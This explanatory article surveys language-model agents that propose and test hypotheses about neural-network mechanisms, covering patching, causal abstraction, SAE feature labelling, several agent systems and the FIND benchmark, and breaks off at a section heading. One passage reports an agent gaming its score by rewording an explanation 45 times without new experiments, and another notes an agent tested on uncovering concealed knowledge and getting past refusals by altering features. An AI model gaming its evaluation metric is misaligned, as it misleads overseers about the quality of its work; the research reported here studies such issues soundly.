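# Language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses about how neural networks work

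## What a hypothesis about a network's mechanism claims, and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights, but they do not choose the steps the trained network uses to answer questions or add numbers, and mostly do not know them. Researchers try to recover those steps by proposing an explanation of what some part of the network does, running an experiment on that part, and revising the explanation if the result contradicts it. In the past few years, some of them have begun to hand this work to interpretability agents, which are language models that choose experiments on another network, run them as code, and revise their explanations based on the results.

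A mechanistic hypothesis, whether proposed by a person or an agent, is a claim about what a part of a network computes. It is specific enough to predict what will happen when someone changes that part.

### The parts of a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how transformers work to readers without a technical background. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors step by step. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. A token's running state from layer to layer is called its residual stream.

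Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information only from that position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of many neurons, simple units that each output a single number. After the last layer, a final step converts the state at each position into a score for every token the model could produce next.

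A component is a part of a network that can be studied by itself, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) recounts the landmark case, a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model uses this circuit to correctly complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification.

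Neurons are awkward units of study because many respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, provided that each property is rarely present. It does so by giving each property a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, instead of its own neuron. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

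Rewriting a network's activations as features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses a good deal of information. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE therefore gives a partial inventory of what a network represents, and the features it finds depend on the data used to train the SAE.

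### Finding the parts and explaining them

Localisation means finding which components matter for a behaviour, and explanation means working out what each of them does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a component with a strong effect on the output may hold only a small part of the mechanism, so localisation alone does not provide an explanation.

A very small network shows the gap. It is a transformer with two layers, from a benchmark that Khan and colleagues assembled out of networks modelled on known programs, and it does one thing. At every position in a sequence of letters, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are 'x'. Given ('c', 'x', 'a'), it outputs (0, 1/2, 1/3). Two components matter, the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. Here are three accounts of what they do:

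- Hypothesis A (marks): the MLP writes a mark of 1 wherever the letter is 'x' and 0 elsewhere, and the head averages the marks up to the current position.
- Hypothesis B (identity): the MLP passes on which letter stands at each position, and the head picks out the 'x's and computes their share.
- Hypothesis C (position): the MLP encodes only each letter's place in the sequence, and the head gets the letters themselves from the residual stream, which carries them past the MLP.

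All three give the correct fractions on every input, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by watching the network's answers. Deleting the MLP's output does not help much either. Under A and B the head would lose its information about the letters, and under C it could lose the number of letters to divide by. The fractions would be wrong in each case, so the researcher would confirm only that the MLP matters.

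### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory of causal abstraction gives a general form for hypotheses like these and a way to test them. In the version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a hypothesis consists of a simple algorithm with named variables and an alignment between that algorithm and the network. The alignment assigns each variable to a set of components and specifies which activations stand for which values of the variable. Anything in the network that isn't assigned to a variable counts as detail that the explanation can ignore.

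For hypothesis A the algorithm is short. Let mᵢ be 1 if the letter at position i is 'x' and 0 otherwise. The output at position n is

yₙ = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n.

The match assigns m₃, for example, to the MLP's activation at position three, and the averaging to the head in the second layer.

Such a match is a faithful account if corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have the same effect. The standard test is the interchange intervention. The experimenter picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and saves the activation that the match assigns to one of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on the base, replace the same activation with the saved one, and read the output. They make the same swap in the algorithm, running it on the base with the variable set to its value on the source. Geiger and colleagues score a hypothesis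 by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

One test replaces only the MLP's activation at position three in the base, ('c', 'x', 'a'), with the one from the source, ('c', 'x', 'x'). Under hypothesis A, the marks on the base are 0, 1, 0. The swap changes the last mark to 1, so the third output should be (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, while the first two stay at 0 and 1/2. This is a fairly bold prediction because the network's input is still ('c', 'x', 'a') and the letter 'a' is still in its residual stream, yet the output should be as though the third letter were 'x'.

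Hypothesis C predicts that the output stays at 1/3, because the position is the same in both inputs and the swap therefore replaces an activation with an identical one. Hypothesis B predicts 2/3, because the head now receives an 'x' from the MLP and counts it.

An agent built by Khan and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on the actual network, replacing the MLP's activation for an 'x' with its activation for a 'c' and then the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means that the output shifts fully. These results rule out the position hypothesis but don't distinguish the marks hypothesis from the identity hypothesis. More swaps wouldn't separate them either, because both predict the same normalised effect for any letter's activation inserted at any position.

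The two hypotheses differ in what the MLP should output for letters other than 'x'. If it only marks 'x', as hypothesis A claims, its activations for 'a', 'b' and 'c' should be nearly the same. If it passes on the letter's identity, as hypothesis B claims, they should differ clearly from one another. The agent had found a distance of about 2.65 between the activation for 'x' and those for other letters, but only 0.04 to 0.07 among the other letters, which fits hypothesis A and not B. The program behind the network also supports A, since it computes a yes-or-no variable for 'x' and averages it over the sequence so far.

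Both measurements are needed, because the distances show only what the MLP writes and in what form, and the swaps show only that the later head uses it.

### The standard tools

Most experiments on components use a few techniques, which either intervene on the network or only observe it.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, overwrites a component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see how the network's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for a network. Ablation gives good evidence that a component matters but usually poor evidence about why, since it removes everything the component contributes at once. It can be more informative when the hypothesis is precise enough to predict the resulting output. For example, if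 a quarter of all letters in the data are 'x', then hypothesis A implies that replacing the MLP's activations with their average turns every mark into 1/4, so the network should output 1/4 at every position.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The swap at position three was an example. Patching is usually called an "interchange intervention" when it is used to test a stated hypothesis. Because the two inputs can differ in a single respect, patching is much more selective than ablation, but it detects only components that behave differently on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about the country that Angela Merkel leads and the other about the country that Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any component that determines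 that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring either one alone has no effect, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly dismiss both. If either component is enough, breaking one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour.

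The second situation occurs in real models. In the circuit for indirect objects, some attention heads contribute little until an experimenter disables one of the main heads, and then they produce part of its effect. One study found that these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the main head would reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution.

The logit lens, by contrast, reads a network's state without changing it. It applies the model's final step, which scores possible next tokens, to a state from the middle of the network to show which tokens that state is closest to. Lincroft and colleagues used it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, on the token "Tower", the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. This showed that the state contained information about the place, but not that the model was using it. They then patched that state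 into a sentence beginning "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", which established that the state affects the answer.

Observing a component and intervening on it often lead to different conclusions about its importance. In a circuit that Meta's Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Khan and colleagues list components that look important through the logit lens but have little effect under intervention.

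Attention patterns record how much weight a head gives to each position. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes them as simple but useful for forming hypotheses about what a head does. They are useful for little else. If hypothesis A is correct, the head should give each letter a weight of one third at the third letter. But an even split would also be consistent with hypothesis B, because the pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, not what information it takes.

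Probes have the same weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that its success shows only that the activations correlate with the property. In the network that counts 'x's, a probe might well learn to tell 'a' from 'c' by the tiny differences that remain between their activations. A researcher who relied on the probe could conclude that the MLP passes on each letter's identity, even though the head doesn't use these differences.

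### What a passed test leaves open

Hypotheses A and B are easy to tell apart once someone has thought of both, but there may be further rivals that nobody has thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different subsets of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each subset, there were on average 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match them to the network. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, through 159 different matches in total.

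Most of these explanations contradict one another, and wider networks have far more of them. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that a language model, which performs many tasks, has fewer competing explanations than a toy network. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but it seems fair to argue, as they do, that anyone who thinks the problem fades with size has to show it.

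If a researcher may match activations to variables in an arbitrarily complicated way, the match itself can do the computing that the hypothesis attributes to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange intervention accuracies above 80% for networks with random weights when the match could be non-linear. A high score is therefore little evidence for a hypothesis unless the experimenter restricts the match beforehand. This objection does not apply to the hypotheses about the 'x' network, since each matches a whole MLP activation to one simple quantity.

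Another gap comes from changing one component at a time, which is how most researchers patch. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work through the case of two components, the first feeding the second. Summarise their outputs as two numbers, a and b, with normal values a₀ and b₀. If the experimenter patches the first component, the second recomputes its output, and in the simplest case the pair moves along a line b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches the second, a stays at a₀ and only b moves. Now take any hypothesis about how the network's output depends on a and b, and add to it some multiple of

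(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

This extra term is zero everywhere on both lines, so the old and new hypotheses predict the same result for every patch of a single component. Their predictions differ once both components change together. In general, an experiment can distinguish two hypotheses only if it puts the network into a state where their predictions differ.

Real networks are not exactly linear, and single patches in them can be partly sensitive to interactions between components. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues never found single patches completely insensitive to the interactions they considered. In 171 of the runs, though, the interaction was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both components at once. They also ran the missing test on one link in the circuit for indirect objects. In the median run, changing the earlier head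 changed the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This suggests that researchers who relied on single patches missed little on that link, but Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

### Where hypotheses come from

Causal abstraction provides a standard for judging a candidate explanation, but not a way to find one. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and that earlier researchers proposed a few by hand. Even for XOR, which has only two inputs, there were 56 formulas to consider at the depth they allowed.

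Hypotheses tend to be guesses based on observation. The agent that studied the 'x' network first saw that one letter's activations stood apart from the rest, then proposed that the MLP detects that letter. Sharkey and colleagues describe human researchers doing much the same on a larger scale. These researchers use intuition to come up with a testable idea about a component, design a custom experiment for it, and repeat the process several times before they are satisfied. The published paper usually presents only the final description, so there is little record of the ideas that failed or of how the researchers arrived at the one that worked.

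Intuition is also biased toward the ways a person would do the task. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms rather than by carrying digits. The researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

Programs can now prune a network down to the components that matter for a task by running or approximating large numbers of patches, but researchers still mostly work out by hand what those components do. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls this step subjective and hard to scale. Someone has to look for patterns across many experimental results and write new prompts to test each idea. According to Haklay and colleagues, this is why a circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers and a good deal of time. One published circuit in LLaMA-7B, which keeps track of which object is in which box, has 64 attention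 heads.

Better tools alone do not remove the difficulty. Lincroft and colleagues gave the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning. Most of those who finished the exercise found something interesting on their own prompts. They struggled with the programming and with designing experiments that would support a general conclusion, and one produced more variations than anyone could read. A circuit of 64 heads requires that kind of design work for each head, with rival hypotheses and a measurement to distinguish them.

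## From labelling a neuron once to choosing one's own experiments

Language models ran no experiments when they were first used to explain components on a large scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Many later systems start from this method or use a method derived from it as their baseline.

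### Explaining a neuron from its strongest activations

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives these texts as lists of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and writes a phrase describing what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then receives the phrase and some evaluation text, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

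score = corr(s, a).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

This score ignores what the neuron does to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter one, which overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the network's output moves:

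ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average).

D(predicted) is the average distance between the output probabilities of the altered network and those of the intact one. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron's average activation replaces its real activations. An explanation that scores 0 is therefore no better than knowing the neuron's average. Because this test takes a lot of compute, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

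Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the explanations with the highest confidence, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

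Part of the trouble is that GPT-4 receives limited evidence. If all 20 texts contain the word "can't", GPT-4 cannot tell whether the neuron responds to that word or to any contraction ending in "n't". A sentence with "won't" would decide between the two hypotheses, but GPT-4 cannot test one. The texts also don't show what a neuron's activation leads to. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences.

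OpenAI partly remedied this by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise its explanation, which raised scores. In its announcement, OpenAI also set a larger goal of having models "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher would.

Labelling in one pass nevertheless became the standard, largely because it is cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 cost about $1,300, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Its software, Delphi, gives a judge easier tasks than the simulator had. In detection scoring, the judge reads a label and several texts and picks the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The fuzzing prompt in *Automatically Interpreting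 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example with a label about positions in American football. The marked words "tight end" in one text fit the label, but "about" and "men" in another do not.

Some recent methods need even less evidence. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tuned a language model to describe a feature from its direction in activation space, without collecting texts for each new feature.

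### What makes a system an agent

An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments, and each result must be able to change both its explanation and which experiment it runs next. An explainer that works from fixed data is one-shot, even if it drafts fifty labels and keeps the best.

Some methods fall between labelling a neuron once and choosing one's own experiments. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* looks for sentences that closely resemble a feature's activating texts but do not activate it, and uses them to find labels that are too broad. These sentences do test the label, but a similarity measure selects them, whereas an agent would write or pick sentences to resolve a particular doubt about the label.

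An algorithm that only locates components is not an agent either, even if it runs thousands of experiments, because it has no explanation to revise. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual task as finding a sparse part of a transformer's computation graph that is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. In the network that counts 'x's, even a perfect search would not show whether the MLP marks each 'x' or passes on every letter's identity.

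To start, an agent needs access to a network, a component or a question about one, and usually some initial evidence, such as the texts that activate the component most. Its tools are functions it can call, for example to run a sentence through the network and return a feature's activation, or to amplify the feature and return the changed output. Let H be the set of hypotheses the agent currently holds, and E the list of experiments so far with their results. The agent then works as follows:

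1. Propose one or more hypotheses H from the initial evidence E.
2. Choose an experiment x in light of H and E, ideally one on which the hypotheses disagree.
3. Run x on the network, observe the result r, and add the pair (x, r) to E.
4. Compare r with what each hypothesis predicted, and keep, reject or rewrite the hypotheses accordingly.
5. Return to step 2 unless the stopping rule applies. Typical rules are that the best hypothesis has stopped changing, that it passes a set threshold, or that the budget has run out.
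6. Output the surviving hypothesis, or several if the component has several roles, together with the evidence.

A one-shot explainer carries out only the first and last steps. The first agents to run the whole loop appeared in 2023 and 2024, and their developers tested them on functions and neurons whose rules were known. The agents below work on language models whose features have no known correct explanation.

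### Testing labels for features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) follows the loop closely. Its agent uses GPT-5 throughout. It begins with the ten texts that most activate an SAE feature and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should leave the feature inactive. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs it and measures the activation. It accepts the hypothesis if the activation is strong and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the result partly matches the hypothesis, the agent revises it. If the result clearly contradicts the hypothesis, the agent may keep it for the moment and write a different test to find out what went wrong. The loop ends when every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or when the agent runs out of turns.

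Testing improved the label for one feature of Qwen3-4B. The one-shot label was English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features, using GPT-5 for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write new sentences from the label alone. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's peak activation in the original ten texts. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate was about 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for the agent's. The agent's labels improved the correlation between simulated and true activations much less, from about 0.64 to 0.71.

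The larger gain somewhat overstates how well the agent does. The evaluation consists of writing a sentence from a label and checking the activation, which the agent already does in its own loop. It also doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow, so "responds to 'can't'" would get full marks even if the feature also responded to "couldn't". The correlation does penalise such omissions, at least when the missing cases occur in the held-out texts, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide.

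In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues found that starting with more hypotheses helped little. The correlation was 0.648 with five hypotheses, 0.664 with ten, and 0.667 with fifteen. They found that the additional hypotheses were often redundant.

### Competing explanations and matched controls

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system with two loops, one to explain features and one to find them. In the explanation loop, the agent holds several competing hypotheses. For each, it writes and runs 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not.

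The agent then scores every hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a judge's rating of how well the label fits the activating texts, and Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference in average activation between the two groups of prompts, divided by their pooled standard deviation. The agent ranks the hypotheses on each measure, averages the ranks, and uses the weakest measures to decide what to revise. Poor detection, for example, suggests that a label is too broad. The loop stops when the top hypothesis stays the same, its average rank improves by less than half a place, and new controls reveal no new counterexamples. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as having several roles.

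In the main result, a refined label ranked above the one-shot label for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hypotheses, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But the ranking compares one one-shot label with four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. In the detailed results for Gemini on one layer, the one-shot label won 20.5% of the time and each refined label won between 17.5% and 24.5%, close to the 20% expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won 34% to 39% of the time, more often than any single refined label, which suggests that the weaker model's revisions often made labels worse. The win rates are therefore little evidence that refinement helps on average.

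Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature had a one-shot label about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. Prompts written for the best French label gave a Cohen's d of 2.53, against 0.00 for the one-shot label. Even here the measurements are noisy, because there are so few prompts that much depends on which ones the agent happens to write. Another refined label described informal French in nearly the same words, yet its d was −0.72, meaning that its own prompts activated the feature less than the controls did.

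With GPT-4o mini, the loop took 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, at a cost of 0.6 cents. That is 34 times the cost of a one-shot label, but a thousand features would still cost only about $6.

### Finding features worth explaining

SAE dictionaries contain tens of thousands of features per layer, and a researcher interested in, say, Spanish does not know which ones to examine. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search loop starts with a set of labelled prompts and records how strongly each feature activates on each prompt. It compresses these records and builds a nearest-neighbour graph that links each prompt to the 15 others with the most similar activations. An algorithm divides the graph into groups of densely linked prompts. For each group, a statistical test identifies features that are more active inside the group than outside it, with a correction for the large number of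 tests. A language model then screens these candidate features.

The researchers used 10,000 prompts in 20 languages to test whether the graph picks up real categories. The graph scored 0.315 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true languages and 0 means chance. The better of two standard clustering methods scored 0.130. The screening then discarded nearly all candidates, keeping 6 of 3,394 for Arabic and Hebrew together.

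This search is closer to localisation than to explanation, because it relies mostly on a fixed statistical procedure and outputs a list of features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on the neurons of a small code-writing transformer that had most of its weights set to zero and that other researchers had analysed by hand. It recovered two of the four neurons those researchers had found to be responsible for closing strings, in under two minutes compared with roughly a day of human work. However, the prompts were already sorted into categories that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings, so people had supplied the distinction that the two neurons make.

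### Separating the roles of one neuron

A single label describes a neuron poorly if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the label before refining it. GPT-4o first writes long, inclusive explanations from the texts that most activate the neuron, then breaks them into single conditions such as "activates on the symbol '#' in code comments". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings. GPT-4o then refines one representative from each group for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives earlier wordings with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and a simulator determines which one best predicts the neuron's activations.

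On average, NeuronScope found about five roles per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested, for example from 0.489 to 0.589 in layer 5 of Qwen3-4B. The baseline was NeuronScope without refinement, so these gains show that rewording labels in response to a score helps, but not whether separate roles beat an ordinary single label. The paper compares NeuronScope with an earlier one-shot method only through side-by-side examples.

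In some of those examples, the roles may not be distinct. One neuron had a one-shot label listing small American cities with universities, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three roles: the token "Rolla", cities known for an institution, and the names of any populated places in the world. The last includes the other two, so the three may be one hypothesis stated at three levels of breadth. Testing the neuron on a sentence about an obscure village would help settle this, but NeuronScope writes no test sentences. Although it has feedback and several components called agents, it never chooses an experiment on the network, so it does not meet the definition of an interpretability agent.

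### What the scores reward

In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reading labels instead of scoring them. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and checked Delphi's explanation of each against criteria such as clear scope and attention to edge cases. Nineteen explanations, or 38%, failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the inputs to a feature that was better understood through its effect on the next token. Two were false, and three were too unclear or wordy to use. One of those three took 89 words to describe what a person described in 14.

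They then built an agent to fix these failures. It could write sentences that should or should not activate a feature, change one element in a matched pair, try to break its own hypothesis, and amplify the feature to see what the model wrote. In some cases this clearly helped. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent correctly identified nouns about television. But on the 27 features for which they scored all three sources of explanations, the agent did no better than Delphi, and experts in mechanistic interpretability did much worse than both:

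| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding score | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean meaning that any explainer could find. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi tied, but not why the experts averaged 14 points below the agent and 16 below Delphi. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had reached a ceiling.

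One feature suggests a better explanation. Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. According to the human label, the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%, not far above chance. Yet anyone who applied it correctly would also accept every text containing "so far", so the low score probably reflects the judge's trouble applying a longer rule more than a mistake in the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the judging, and a stronger model might have rated the human explanations higher.

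The agent adapted to the scoring too. On one feature it tested four theories, then reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without running another experiment. It had a tool for amplifying features to see their effects but rarely used it, because describing those effects did not raise its score. As the developers adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's.

The study is small, and the people who judged the human explanations to be better had also set the criteria for judging them. It still shows that two explanations with equal scores may not be equally good. Two other papers give independent reasons to be cautious about such scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the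 labels for their features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) traces most of the variation in such scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, so a difference of a few points between two systems may be weak evidence that one system's explanations are better.

Agents that only tie on ordinary features may still do better on hard ones. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that ran their own tests had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. But on published circuits, another agent did no better than a one-shot explainer.

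### Scoring what a feature does

If agents neglect interventions because the scores do not reward them, a different score should change their behaviour. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built DAFI, an agent that must explain what activates an SAE feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected.

To test the input side of an explanation, a language model writes prompts that the explanation covers and similar prompts just outside its scope. Let A be the share of covered prompts that activate the feature and B the share of outside prompts that leave it inactive. The score is their harmonic mean, 2AB/(A + B), which is low if either share is low. For example, an explanation with A = 1 and B = 0.2 scores only 0.33. A label that is too narrow lowers B. If the label is "can't" but the feature also responds to "won't", then outside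 prompts containing "won't" will activate the feature. To test the output side, the agent amplifies the feature in a context that activates it and records which tokens become more or less likely. An explanation scores higher for describing the tokens that become more likely and lower for including those that become less likely.

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on the input side, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' agent. On the output side, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier non-agentic method. DAFI had an advantage in these comparisons because it revised its explanations against the same scores. Its input-side gain from 82.1% for the first draft to 91.4% for the final version has the same weakness, but the tests use real activations, so rewording alone would not be enough to raise the score.

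DAFI can also gather its first evidence without a corpus, by inserting each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and seeing which ones activate the feature. Explanations that began this way had slightly lower final scores, at 88.5%, but in some cases the method found triggers missing from the available corpus examples.

Liu, Li and colleagues compared input and output for 215 features with good explanations of both, and found that the two had different meanings in 70.7% of them. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", though the researchers could not establish why. Most one-shot explainers produce labels based only on activating texts, which would leave out what such features promote.

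Even a complete account of one feature reveals little about how features work together. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about a whole computation, such as whether a prediction depends on a spurious feature. The agent gathers evidence by following the links in an attribution graph, where nodes are features and links are causal influences between them. They tested whether it could detect spurious features, bring out knowledge that a model had been trained to conceal, and get past a model's refusals by changing the model's features. On all three tasks it matched or beat specialised methods that did not use the graph. Evaluating the agent by its results avoids the problem of a judge that prefers short labels, although an agent can reach the right answer while misreading some of the features.

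## Tests on functions and neurons whose rule is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a feature in a trained network, so researchers can grade an agent's explanation only indirectly. They can check how well it predicts activations, or compare it with what a person wrote about the same feature, but the person may also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues point out that grading is also difficult because agents write open-ended explanations that can vary substantially between runs.

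Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by building the function themselves. Suppose a researcher writes a function that takes a country's name and returns its capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The researcher knows the correct rule before any agent sees the function. The researcher can also make the task harder by adding an exception, like the one for South America, and check whether the agent finds it.

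### FIND, a benchmark of built functions

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built over 2,000 functions of this kind and an agent to study them. A thousand of the functions take numbers and use formulas such as ax + b, |x| or a sine wave. About 15% of these combine two formulas, 15% add random noise to the output, and 15% replace the output with noise on part of the range. Another 15% replace the formula with a small neural network trained to approximate it.

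Another thousand functions change strings, for example by reversing them or replacing one letter with another. Most combine two operations, so "apple" might become "elppb".

The remaining 275 functions take words and imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, such as chess or Greek mythology, and 60 respond to either of two. To build one, the researchers instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 otherwise. The function's output is

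s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, so these functions follow their rules well but not perfectly. The last 75 functions map words to facts, such as a country to its capital, and 50 of them have an exception like the one for South America.

The agent has black-box access, so it can call a function on any inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the code or Vicuna's instructions. After testing, it describes the function in words, and for functions on numbers and strings it also writes code.

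Let f be a numeric function and g the agent's code for it. The code counts as a success if its normalised error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

is below 0.1 for inputs between −128 and 128. For strings, the researchers compared outputs on ten test inputs and counted only exact matches.

A matching test scores descriptions written in words. A judge model reads the agent's description and three examples, one from the function and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the example that fits. For a function about Greek mythology, the three might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judge, a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna, picked correctly at least 95% of the time when given the true descriptions. The researchers preferred this test to comparing descriptions directly because GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same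 concept when asked to compare them.

### Two functions, step by step

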